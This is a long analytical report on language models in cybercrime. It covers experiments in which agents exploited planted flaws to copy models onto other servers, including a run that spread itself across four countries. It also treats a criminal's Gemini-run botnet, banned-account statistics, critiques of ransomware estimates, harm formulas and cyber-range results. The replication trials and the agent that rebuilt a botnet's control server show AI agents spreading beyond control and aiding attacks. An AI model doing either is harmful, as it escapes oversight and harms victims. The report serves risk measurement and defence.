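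In each run, the agent had to break into a practice server through a deliberately planted flaw, copy a model and its scaffolding there, and get the copy to answer requests. The open-weight Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The closed Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Produced a working copy | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
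|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only nine months after Claude Opus 4, so the current models would probably do better still. Refusals were inconsistent, with the larger Qwen model refusing in 62 per cent of runs in this test, none in a second round against a different flaw and 78 per cent in a third.

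The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A single run shows that this is possible but gives little idea of how often it would work.

A model could keep spreading by itself only if each copy produced more than one new copy on average. At the larger Qwen model's 19 per cent success rate, each copy would need to attack at least six servers like the first one. At the second round's 9 per cent, it would need to attack about twelve. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an undisturbed copy might manage this within a day if it could find the servers.

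Finding suitable servers would be much harder outside the laboratory. The researchers told the agent where each target was, gave every target an easy flaw and left out the defences a company would normally have. The targets also stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The larger model takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two expensive processors, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle. For now, a criminal who wants many devices would do better with a small conventional program and a model on one central machine.

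### Giving the orders

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes the clearest case of a model running a real botnet. The security company obtained 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with an agent running on Google's Gemini in March and April 2026. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. He typed requests in Russian, such as to list the machines online or the files on the doctor's computer, and the agent sent the commands and reported the results.

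The six minutes in the title are the time the agent took to set up a new control server after security software began blocking the old connections. When the criminal returned from a break about an hour and a half later, none of the hijacked computers had connected to the new server. The agent eventually worked out that the old server was still receiving some of their traffic and told him to shut it down. The computers were all back under his control 2 hours and 40 minutes after the work began, which is still quick for someone who did none of the debugging himself.

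Trend Micro argues that this used to require years of specialised experience. But it also thinks an experienced developer could have written the code within a day, and novices could already pay for botnet setup in 2018. The agent's main contribution was probably the routine upkeep, which took up much of booter operators' time.

The agent refused when the criminal asked for a tool that would spread by itself. In the logs, he generally moved on to other work when he couldn't get past a refusal.

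Controlling eight computers is also very different from controlling 200,000 cameras. The criminal wanted to know what was on each computer, so an agent that could search them one by one was useful. An operator who floods websites with traffic mostly sends the same command to every device, which ordinary software does well.

A model can still advise on how to manage a larger group of machines. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, describes a botnet whose controller sends information about its machines to a model, which reviews it and proposes what to do next. Ordinary hijacked devices in the botnet do not run this review. The operator has to approve the more serious actions, but the controller can carry out some minor ones automatically. Joe Security studied the program with an analysis tool that it sells. The findings are good evidence of what the controller can do, but not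 of how well the model's advice works in practice.

Both operators depended on a model run by an outside company, which could cut them off. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven models small enough that malware might one day carry them. With detailed instructions, the best one reliably wrote code for two simple tasks on an already hijacked machine, but the researchers consider such models still too demanding for widespread use. If that changes, hijacked machines could write some of their own code without contacting a central server, and defenders would have no server or model provider to shut down.

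### Surviving takedowns

Botnets could survive attempts to shut them down long before language models existed. Authorities and security experts dismantled the Sality botnet in September 2026, after it had run for 23 years (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). Sality was a peer-to-peer botnet, meaning its machines could pass information among themselves instead of all depending on one server. TuxBot's developer included a similar system among five backup channels, three of which worked.

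The criminal in the Gemini case relied on rebuilding his control server quickly. He kept a few pages of instructions that a new session could use to restore it on another machine. Trend Micro expects other criminals to share such files, which would make takedowns less effective.

This concern is reasonable for servers, but a takedown can also remove the addresses that hijacked machines contact, or clean the machines themselves. In November 2026 the Dutch police announced such an operation against Gootloader, malware that had led to ransomware attacks. Police in several countries seized 218 domain names and cleaned 681 infected websites (Politie, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*, 2026). Even with a model that can replace a server in minutes, the criminals would have to infect those websites again, much as Mirai's operators had to recapture devices after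 every restart.

### Earning money

There is very little evidence that a model has made a botnet more profitable. TuxBot's developer built a control panel for renting out attacks, with accounts and limits for each customer, but the function for mining cryptocurrency was an empty placeholder. Even with a working rental panel, an operator would still have to find customers, answer their complaints and launder their payments.

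The man with the dental-clinic botnet had modest results. Across his wider operation, which also included fraud and password theft, Trend Micro counted 29 website administrator accounts cracked, one company infiltrated and one cryptocurrency wallet emptied. It concluded that AI had increased the scale of his work without guaranteeing large-scale success.

In three reported cases involving botnets and AI, the AI was the target or the route of infection, so they are not evidence that a model can build or run a botnet. *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) describes a botnet that hijacked AI servers to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026), the sellers of another botnet, x47.c, advertised that it could use up victims' paid access to AI services. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations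 Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a demonstration in which researchers ran code on other people's machines by exploiting AI assistants' tendency to invent things.

### Why are there so few cases?

Botnet operators probably need models less than ransomware attackers, who have to find a way through an unfamiliar network, where agents are useful. Botnets mostly repeat the same steps on many similar devices. *The Industrialization of Botnets*, by Verma, Patel and Dulude, reports that operators have already automated much of this and that some exploit new flaws within hours of disclosure.

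Investigators would also miss many cases. The owner of a hijacked camera rarely notices the infection, whereas a ransomware victim receives a demand and often calls in a security company. Even when analysts obtain the malware, they usually have only the compiled program, without the comments in the source code. Unit 42 could identify the model's work in TuxBot because it had the source code, and Trend Micro got its logs because the criminal had accidentally exposed his files.

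The growth of botnets doesn't show whether a model can build and run one either. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites figures from Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, showing that botnet activity rose by 26 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 24 per cent in the second, or about 56 per cent over the year. Hackread attributes much of this rise to Mirai's descendants, whose operators could have achieved it without a model.

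Few botnets are known to contain model-written code, probably mainly because a developer can hide a model's part in it just by removing the comments. Botnets controlled by a model are harder to disguise. A controller like ToxNetV2's has to contain instructions for consulting a model, and analysts can find those in the finished program. The small number of such cases therefore more likely means that few operators have seen a reason to build one.

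## How much cybercrime involves language models?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of cybercrime that involves language models. Two widely reported estimates put it above 80 per cent for ransomware. One included every attack by eight groups that its researchers believed used AI, and the other relied on answers from victims, who seldom know what tools an attacker used. Better evidence comes from accounts that a model developer banned and from logs that attackers left behind. This evidence shows that many criminals use models, mostly to prepare attacks, but it does not show what share of all attacks those criminals carry out.

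### What investigators can and can't see

The share of attacks that involve a language model is hard to measure because neither victims nor developers can see everything needed to count them. A company hit by ransomware sees its locked files, a phishing message and some malware, but a person or a model could have written the message and the malware. A model's developer sees only its own users' requests, and often doesn't learn whether anyone used the malware that the model helped write. SentinelLABS notes that most of the available information comes from developers' investigators and, more rarely, from victims who find traces of a model.

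The answer also depends on what counts as using AI. Suppose that in 100 ransomware attacks, the attackers used no model in 40, used one only to write or translate text in 45, used one to build software in 13, and let an agent run part of the break-in in 2. A headline could correctly put AI's share at 60 per cent if any use counts, 15 per cent if writing and translating text are excluded, or 2 per cent if only agents count.

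### The 832 banned accounts

One of the most detailed counts comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to compare with the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to the catalogue's techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

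| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a hijacked machine | 56% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

About ten times as many accounts sought malware to prepare an attack (560) as used the model to move through a network (54), which is the part of an attack where the evidence for agents' abilities is strongest. Of the account holders, 80 per cent had misused Claude Code, so lack of access to an agent doesn't explain the gap. Most of them apparently used it to write code.

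Some of the other rows are harder to interpret. An account holder who asked for a program that steals files might count under data collection without having attacked anyone.

The percentages cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught and could document, whose users probably differ from criminals in general. The study probably understates routine uses, because a request to translate a polite but threatening email looks like office work, while a request for malware is fairly easy to recognise. It may overstate the share of people working inside victims' networks, since a long session with an agent leaves plenty of detail to analyse. It excludes criminals who use other companies' models or run their own.

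### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an "AI Risk Enablement Score" from 0 to 100. The score adds together three components: the threat posed by the account holder, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, because an attack fails if any necessary ingredient is missing. Guru and colleagues chose to add them instead. In an invented example, an account holder with clear criminal intent gets working malware from a model, but nobody has found a victim. The account scores 25 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, so the total is 55 with addition but zero with multiplication. They wanted such cases to still get attention, as well as cases where inexperienced users produce something dangerous by accident.

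Because of this choice, a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded or was likely to, as the researchers say. An account can reach medium risk without any known victims, so a rise in the number of medium-risk accounts doesn't necessarily mean that crime has risen.

The score separated accounts in a way that simpler measures could not. An account holder's technical skill and the number of techniques they used were both only weakly related to the rest of the score, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. This attacker stood out by having an agent chain the stages of the attack together.

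The 54 accounts used to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which gives particular weight to work inside a network.

### More dangerous users or better detection?

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 per cent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier uses, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

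Better detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic became about two and a half times as likely to catch higher-risk users and no more likely to catch low-risk ones. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse the model in each half of the year, and that 335 of them are medium risk or higher both times. If Anthropic catches and documents a fifth of everyone in the first half, the study will include 67 higher-risk accounts and 133 low-risk ones, so 33.5 per cent will be higher risk. If it still catches a fifth of the low-risk users in the second half but about half of the others, the study will include 170 higher-risk accounts and 133 low-risk ones, and the higher-risk share will be 56.1 per cent.

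Detection of higher-risk accounts would therefore have to improve about two and a half times relative to detection of low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, but possible for a company that was actively looking for such accounts.

Changes in what people asked for are some evidence of a real shift. Searches for user accounts on a target system rose by 8.9 per cent and automated removal of data by 6.2 per cent, while development of attack tools fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. But these changes are small compared with the jump in risk, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. Better detection of activity inside networks would produce the same pattern.

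Two other things could explain part of the jump. If many accounts scored just below the line between low and medium risk, a small average increase would push a large number of them over it. Newer models could also have raised the score by contributing more to the same request, in which case criminals would be getting more help without having changed their own behavior.

The direction of the trend is probably right, since it fits the agent-run intrusions that Anthropic reported later in 2026. Its size is much less certain, and a 1.7-fold rise in the share of higher-risk accounts doesn't mean that AI-assisted crime rose 1.7-fold.

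### Eight ransomware groups

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of them were researchers at MIT Sloan and two were employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after criticism.

The paper covers 2,811 recorded attacks and links 2,272 of them, or 80.8 per cent, to "AI-enabled" groups. It also lists the number of attacks by each of eight groups, from 815 by LockBit down to 74 by FunkSec, and these add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers had evidently decided that eight groups used AI and then counted every attack by any of them, whether or not anyone had seen AI in that attack. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures the eight groups' share of the recorded attacks rather than the share that involved AI.

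A figure built this way depends heavily on how a few groups are labelled. It would fall from 81 to 52 per cent without LockBit, and to under 3 per cent if only FunkSec counted. Even a correct label would not show how widely a group uses chatbots, because a group with many affiliates may include one person who uses a chatbot and dozens who don't.

The paper also uses the term AI loosely. It cites WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks that spread by themselves, but both date from 2017 and spread by conventional means, much like older computer worms.

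None of this shows that the true share was low. It only means that the paper provides no evidence about it in either direction.

### Asking victims

In October 2026 a different source reported a similar figure. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a survey published by Semperis, which sells products for protecting and recovering the systems that manage users' identities. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight industries in the first half of the year, according to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026).

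The 84 per cent combines the 40 per cent of respondents who reported an AI-based attack with the 44 per cent who reported that attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. Someone who tricks a company's AI assistant into revealing data may not have used a model of their own, so at most the 40 per cent is relevant to how many attackers use one. The two figures add up to exactly 84, which suggests that respondents could choose only one answer or were each counted only once.

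The web page for Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* presents the 84 per cent result as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". But the survey counted respondents, and *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of the organisations had experienced several successful attacks within a year. Suppose that, of 100 organisations, 31 had one attack each and 69 had three, for a total of 238 attacks. If 84 of the organisations had each met AI in just one attack, AI would have featured in 35 per cent of attacks.

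The sample also included only organisations that ransomware had disrupted, as THE Journal points out. If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, a survey of successful attacks will overstate how often attackers use it. This bias would matter little in a study of victims' experiences, but it could make a headline about ransomware in general misleading.

A second survey, Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), found that 65 per cent of ransomware victims believed AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint, which sells email security, surveyed 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026, in Japanese). AI was thought to have helped mainly with phishing, impersonation and credential theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*.

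Oddly, 65 per cent of one group of victims thought AI had made an attack more effective, but only 40 per cent of another group reported an AI-based attack. The surveys covered different people, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Semperis' web page doesn't give the wording of its question or define an AI-based attack, so respondents could have meant anything from a fluent email to an AI agent inside the network.

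### How far can mistaken victims move the figure?

Respondents' guesses would matter less if the mistakes cancelled out, but they may not. Let p be the true share of attacks that used AI, s the share of those that victims correctly recognise, and f the share of other attacks that victims wrongly put down to AI. The share that victims report, r, is then:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

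Suppose victims recognise 60 per cent of AI attacks and wrongly suspect AI in 10 per cent of other attacks. If they report AI in 40 per cent of all attacks, the true share is 60 per cent. If they instead recognise 70 per cent of AI attacks and wrongly suspect AI in 35 per cent of the others, the same reported figure implies a true share of about 14 per cent.

Nobody has measured s or f for either survey. With 1,200 respondents, the margin of error from sampling is only about 3 percentage points, which makes the result look far more precise than it is. False suspicions may well be common in 2026, when news coverage encourages people to suspect that AI wrote any convincing message. In the phishing trials, skilled people wrote messages at least as persuasive as a model's, so a convincing email is poor evidence that a model wrote it.

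The headline figures therefore measure quite different things:

| Source | Figure | Share of what? | What counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 81% | Recorded ransomware attacks, 2023–24 | The researchers believed that the group used AI |
| Semperis | 84% | Surveyed victims | The attack was AI-based or exploited the victim's own AI |
| Semperis | 40% | Surveyed victims | The respondent reported an AI-based attack |
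| Proofpoint | 65% | Surveyed victims | The respondent thought AI had made the attack more effective |
| Guru and colleagues | 67% | Documented accounts that Anthropic had banned | The account holder sought malware |

### Faster attacks or a new kind of attack?

Security researchers who study attackers directly have mostly avoided giving a percentage. In December 2025, SentinelLABS concluded that models were accelerating ransomware without transforming it. It saw attackers working faster, in greater volume and in more languages, but not models producing new kinds of attack at scale. It warned that people could easily mistake a handful of cases for a revolution.

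SentinelLABS thinks that models are speeding up changes that began before they were widely available. Police pressure had already broken up the biggest ransomware brands, small and short-lived crews had replaced them, and state-backed hackers and criminals were becoming harder to tell apart. If SentinelLABS is right, a rise in the number of small crews would be hard to attribute to models alone.

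Some of the evidence comes from criminals' claims about their own products. In mid-2025, for example, a ransomware service called Global Group began advertising a chat feature that it claimed could tailor messages to a victim's revenue and past behaviour. The advertisement shows that the seller expected AI to attract affiliates, but it does not show that a model has negotiated a ransom.

In 2026, Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, collected a large number of logs that attackers had left where others could find them. The logs came from coding agents and similar programs, and recorded what the attackers asked. Talos sorted the activity into three groups: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for undiscovered flaws. It describes attackers' use of AI as "exploding".

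The logs can't show how common such use is, because the collection includes only people who have used a model. It also over-represents careless attackers, since more careful ones would delete their logs. Growth in the collection could reflect more use, more people making mistakes or more researchers looking for logs.

The logs are much better evidence of how models help people with different levels of skill. Talos found that novices could produce working malicious software but struggled to improve it, while skilled attackers built far more sophisticated systems. One man who knew little about programming had a model write software for flooding targets with traffic. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model's replies began to include objections as the purpose became clearer, but by then it had written the basic tool.

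Another user ran a system that emailed old addresses to find out which were still active. It could draw on tens of millions of records. The user knew the email business well but left nearly all the engineering to the model, sometimes with an instruction as short as "u do it". The system never authenticated its messages correctly during the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The model spent much of its time fixing problems its earlier changes had caused. The logs support SentinelLABS's view in one respect, because they show models doing familiar work for people who would otherwise have had to learn it or pay for it.

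### Have the cases of 2026 overtaken this view?

The case of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, suggests how quickly the evidence changed. Soon after the flaw became public in December 2025, a supposed attack program circulated. Researchers found that a model had written it and that it didn't work, and SentinelLABS cited the episode to warn about exaggerated claims. Talos later described an operator with fairly limited programming skills who had used a model to combine public research on the same flaw into a system for stealing credentials and source code. One folder of results held 3,048 files. The operator relied on attack code published by others, and the model helped mainly by turning it into a repeatable process.

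The claim that models haven't created new kinds of attack has held up reasonably well. Sysdig found no new techniques in the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack, even though an agent did most of the work. The attackers in the more recent extortion cases that Anthropic reported also used familiar methods, such as using stolen credentials and copying data.

However, "acceleration" is too weak a word for cases in which attackers apparently used agents to steal data from systems the attackers didn't understand. SentinelLABS judged transformation mainly by attackers' techniques, so it gave less weight to changes in who can carry out an attack and how many people it takes. The best-documented cases of 2026 show larger changes in both than SentinelLABS described.

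They don't show that such attacks are common. In November 2026, Baciu described the 3AM attack on European schools as the first of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated. Sysdig had made a similar claim about JADEPUFFER earlier that year. These statements are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the victim surveys. If agents ran 40 per cent of ransomware attacks and investigators could recognise half of those, the chance of finding none in 20 randomly chosen attacks would be 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. Investigators may recognise far fewer than half, but it is more likely that most of the attacks victims called AI-based used AI in a more limited way than an agent working in their network, or didn't use it at all.

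### Which claims survive?

The evidence easily supports the claim that criminals' use of models is widespread. One developer documented 832 malicious accounts in a year and also banned others. That figure is a minimum for the number of accounts but not for the number of criminals, because one person can open several accounts.

We can also be fairly confident that, among the users Anthropic catches, preparation is much more common than live work inside a network. The gap is tenfold, so it would likely remain even if the company's selection of accounts were considerably biased, though it may have narrowed since the study ended in March 2026. Live use is probably growing, but the evidence for that is weaker. No good evidence supports claims that AI is behind any particular percentage of ransomware attacks.

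A random sample of investigated attacks, including those with no sign of AI, would be the most useful new data and could settle much of what remains uncertain. Investigators would record separately whether a model had written text, built software or chosen actions during the attack, and how strong the evidence was. If the true rate of agent-run attacks were about 5 per cent, measuring it to within 2 percentage points would require roughly 460 cases. Several security companies could pool their records to reach that number, but the sample would still exclude attacks whose victims never called an investigator.

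Victims can't see some traces of model use, but police could look for them on the computers they seize from criminals and record how many contain such evidence and how many don't. This would supply the comparison that Talos's collection lacks, although criminals who are caught may be less careful than those who aren't.

Anthropic could test whether better detection explains the rise in the share of higher-risk accounts by running its current detection system on stored activity from early 2025, as far as its records allow, and scoring both periods by the same rules. If the share still rose from about a third to more than half, better detection would no longer be a good explanation.

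Developers and investigators could also estimate the total number of attacks by comparing their lists. Suppose that investigators identify 40 agent-run attacks in a year, developers identify 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers have then found 30 per cent of the investigators' attacks. If the two groups find attacks independently, the developers' 60 should also be about 30 per cent of all agent-run attacks, which gives a total of about 200. This estimate would be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous attacks. They would also need to account separately for attacks run with downloaded models, which can never appear on a developer's list.

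## How is the added harm estimated?

To estimate the added harm, researchers have to compare expected losses with and without a model's help. Even an accurate count of the attacks that involve models would not show the added harm, because criminals would have carried out many of those attacks anyway. The most detailed published attempt estimated that models raise losses in seven of nine kinds of attack, but its human and simulated experts disagreed widely about how much models add to ransomware losses. Developers mostly skip this calculation and instead set capability thresholds, adding safeguards when a model crosses one.

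### Four factors

The usual formula multiplies four numbers:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The figures in this example are invented:

| Factor | Without a model | Multiplier | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
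| Damage per success | $200,000 | 1.1 | $220,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $200 million | 2.57 | $515 million |

None of the four changes looks dramatic, but together they raise the expected harm about 2.6 times.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose the chance of success is the only uncertain factor, and its true multiplier could be anything from 1 (no help) to 3. The harm with a model would then be between $343 million and $1.03 billion, so the added harm would be between $143 million and $830 million. If instead all four multipliers could be 20 per cent too high or too low, the overall multiplier could be anything from 1.05 to 5.3. Estimates that accurate would be very good, but a panel that made them still might not be able to tell whether the problem was negligible or serious.

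The factors also affect each other. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers who succeed in 5 per cent of their attempts, and a model attracts another 1,000 beginners who succeed in 1 per cent. The number of attackers doubles, but the average chance of success falls to 3 per cent, so harm rises by only 20 per cent. Doubling the first factor without adjusting the others would overestimate the increase.

Damage to victims also differs from income for criminals. The first JADEPUFFER attack, for example, did damage but gave the victim nothing worth paying for. Incompetent attackers with capable agents could therefore add a good deal to the harm while earning very little.

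### Asking experts, human and simulated

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this formula to nine scenarios. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and include access brokers, attacks that flood a target with traffic, sabotage of infrastructure, and ransomware attacks on small and large companies. For each scenario, the team first estimated the harm if models gave attackers no real help, using police, industry and press data that were mostly two or three years old.

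To estimate the chance of success, researchers divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK and assumed that the attacker needed every one of them to work. The overall chance is the product of each tactic's chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked. With five tactics at 60 per cent each, about 7.8 per cent of attacks succeed. Raising each to 70 per cent gives 16.8 per cent, so modest help at every stage can more than double the number of successful attacks.

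Converting a model's test scores into these probabilities is difficult. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to suppose that criminals had a model that could solve everything up to that task, and to estimate each factor along with its highest and lowest plausible values.

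No data link success on benchmark puzzles to success in attacking companies, so this step relies on judgement. It is weakest for phishing, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. Yet amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase in harm at the capability level of late 2025. The estimators justified this by citing what models could already do, such as write personalised emails, which is reasonable but based little on the benchmark scores.

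The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. This took so much work that the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which needed 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

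Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, so these gaps multiply. If each were half the human estimate, the total would be an eighth as large. In the study, the two methods' estimates of the increase could differ by more than a factor of ten.

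The human panel is not a reliable standard either. Its estimates were so skewed that the average increase was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. This can easily happen with a small panel. If eight experts think harm will double and a ninth thinks it will rise 40-fold, the average is a 6.2-fold increase, a figure none of them gave. One expert also estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

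The method estimated that late-2025 models would slightly reduce the harm from ransomware to large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction is probably an artefact of how they gave their estimates. The original estimates allowed for rare, very large losses. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left these out, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. For small companies, the study estimated that there would be more attackers and more successful attacks, but it found no clear sign that models would help the same gangs attack bigger companies.

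Other assumptions push the estimates up. The researchers assumed that criminals had unrestricted access to the models and that defenders did not adapt. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The study is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement, because two people with different totals can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage.

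### Bottlenecks in a ransomware attack

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework identifies the stages of an attack that cost criminals the most, rather than estimating total harm. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, because the framework tracks the cost of a representative set of attacks much as statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods. Testers then give the model tasks based on the costly stages and measure how much it reduces the cost.

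The two would-be extortionists from the earlier example needed 40 hours per victim. The table divides those hours among the stages in invented proportions, then applies the framework to each stage using the evidence on how ransomware groups work.

| Stage | Hours | Main cost to the attacker | Would a model remove a bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | Little, because the ransomware service supplies most of the plan | No |
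| Gaining a foothold | 1 | A few hundred dollars to a broker | Rarely, unless nobody is selling access to the chosen victim |
| Taking over the network | 18 | Skilled work that differs from one network to the next | Yes |
| Finding and copying data | 8 | Slow reading and sorting, often in a foreign language | Yes, mainly by saving time |
| Locking the systems | 1 | A share of the ransom, for rented software | No |
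| Negotiating | 7 | Attention over several days | Possibly, but the evidence is thin |
| Laundering | 3 | Accounts and accomplices more than hours | No |

A model that halves the time needed to take over the network cuts the total to 31 hours, so the pair can attack 29 per cent more victims. This multiplies attempts by 1.29 in the harm formula. A model that does all the work of locking the systems saves one hour and raises the number of victims by less than 3 per cent, even though AI-written ransomware gets far more attention.

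The estimate can depend on which attacker is considered. Rodriguez and colleagues list writing new malware as a bottleneck, which is true for the core group that develops the ransomware but not for an affiliate, who rents the finished product. The bottleneck can also shift to later stages of an attack. If agents cut the work before the ransom demand to almost nothing, the number of attacks that make money would depend on negotiation, laundering and how many victims are willing to pay.

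The framework combines the savings from different stages into a single score, which depends on how the stages are weighted. Suppose a model saves 90 per cent of the time on planning, footholds, locking and laundering, and nothing elsewhere. A simple average over the seven stages gives a saving of 51 per cent, but the pair save only 6.3 of their 40 hours, or 16 per cent, because those four stages take only seven hours. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest weighting stages by how common or critical they are, which would help if the testers chose the weights well.

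They tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of 50 tasks. That result is now out of date, but their complaint that testers neglected detection avoidance is still relevant. In 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave two OpenAI models a set of short tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded at avoiding detection 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Avoiding detection may therefore remain a bottleneck after others have gone, at least against a watchful defender.

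### Tests of whole scenarios

A model may complete each stage of an attack separately but fail to connect them. It may lose track of which passwords open which machines, or keep following a plan that one of its mistakes has made impossible. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a test built to detect such failures. The company studies real incidents, maps the choices the attackers faced and the conditions each step required, and builds new networks around similar choices. Some scenarios include simulated employees, some easier to fool than others, and monitoring tools that respond to the attack. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

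GPT-6 Astra completed these scenarios 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed nine of the ten at least once. Irregular did the work with OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, although a high score on such a test is not good publicity.

AISI also uses two cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out long attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "The Last Ones" as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and "Cooling Tower" as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Newer OpenAI models have since completed a harder range.

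Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 could have a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that one is better. The rates also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised the limit on the text they could process, up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), and it expected further gains beyond that.

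Scores on long attacks can jump suddenly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each step would finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and one with a 98.4 per cent chance would finish 60 per cent. A gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. A model that almost never finishes may be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that often does.

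Scenario tests are the best available evidence on orchestration, but they don't measure the chance of success used in the harm formula. AISI's two ranges had no defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network. Neither test measures what a criminal could achieve without the model, as the RAND trial did. A rise from 27 to 59 per cent on CyScenarioBench does not mean twice as many real attacks would succeed.

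### Developers' thresholds

Developers use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
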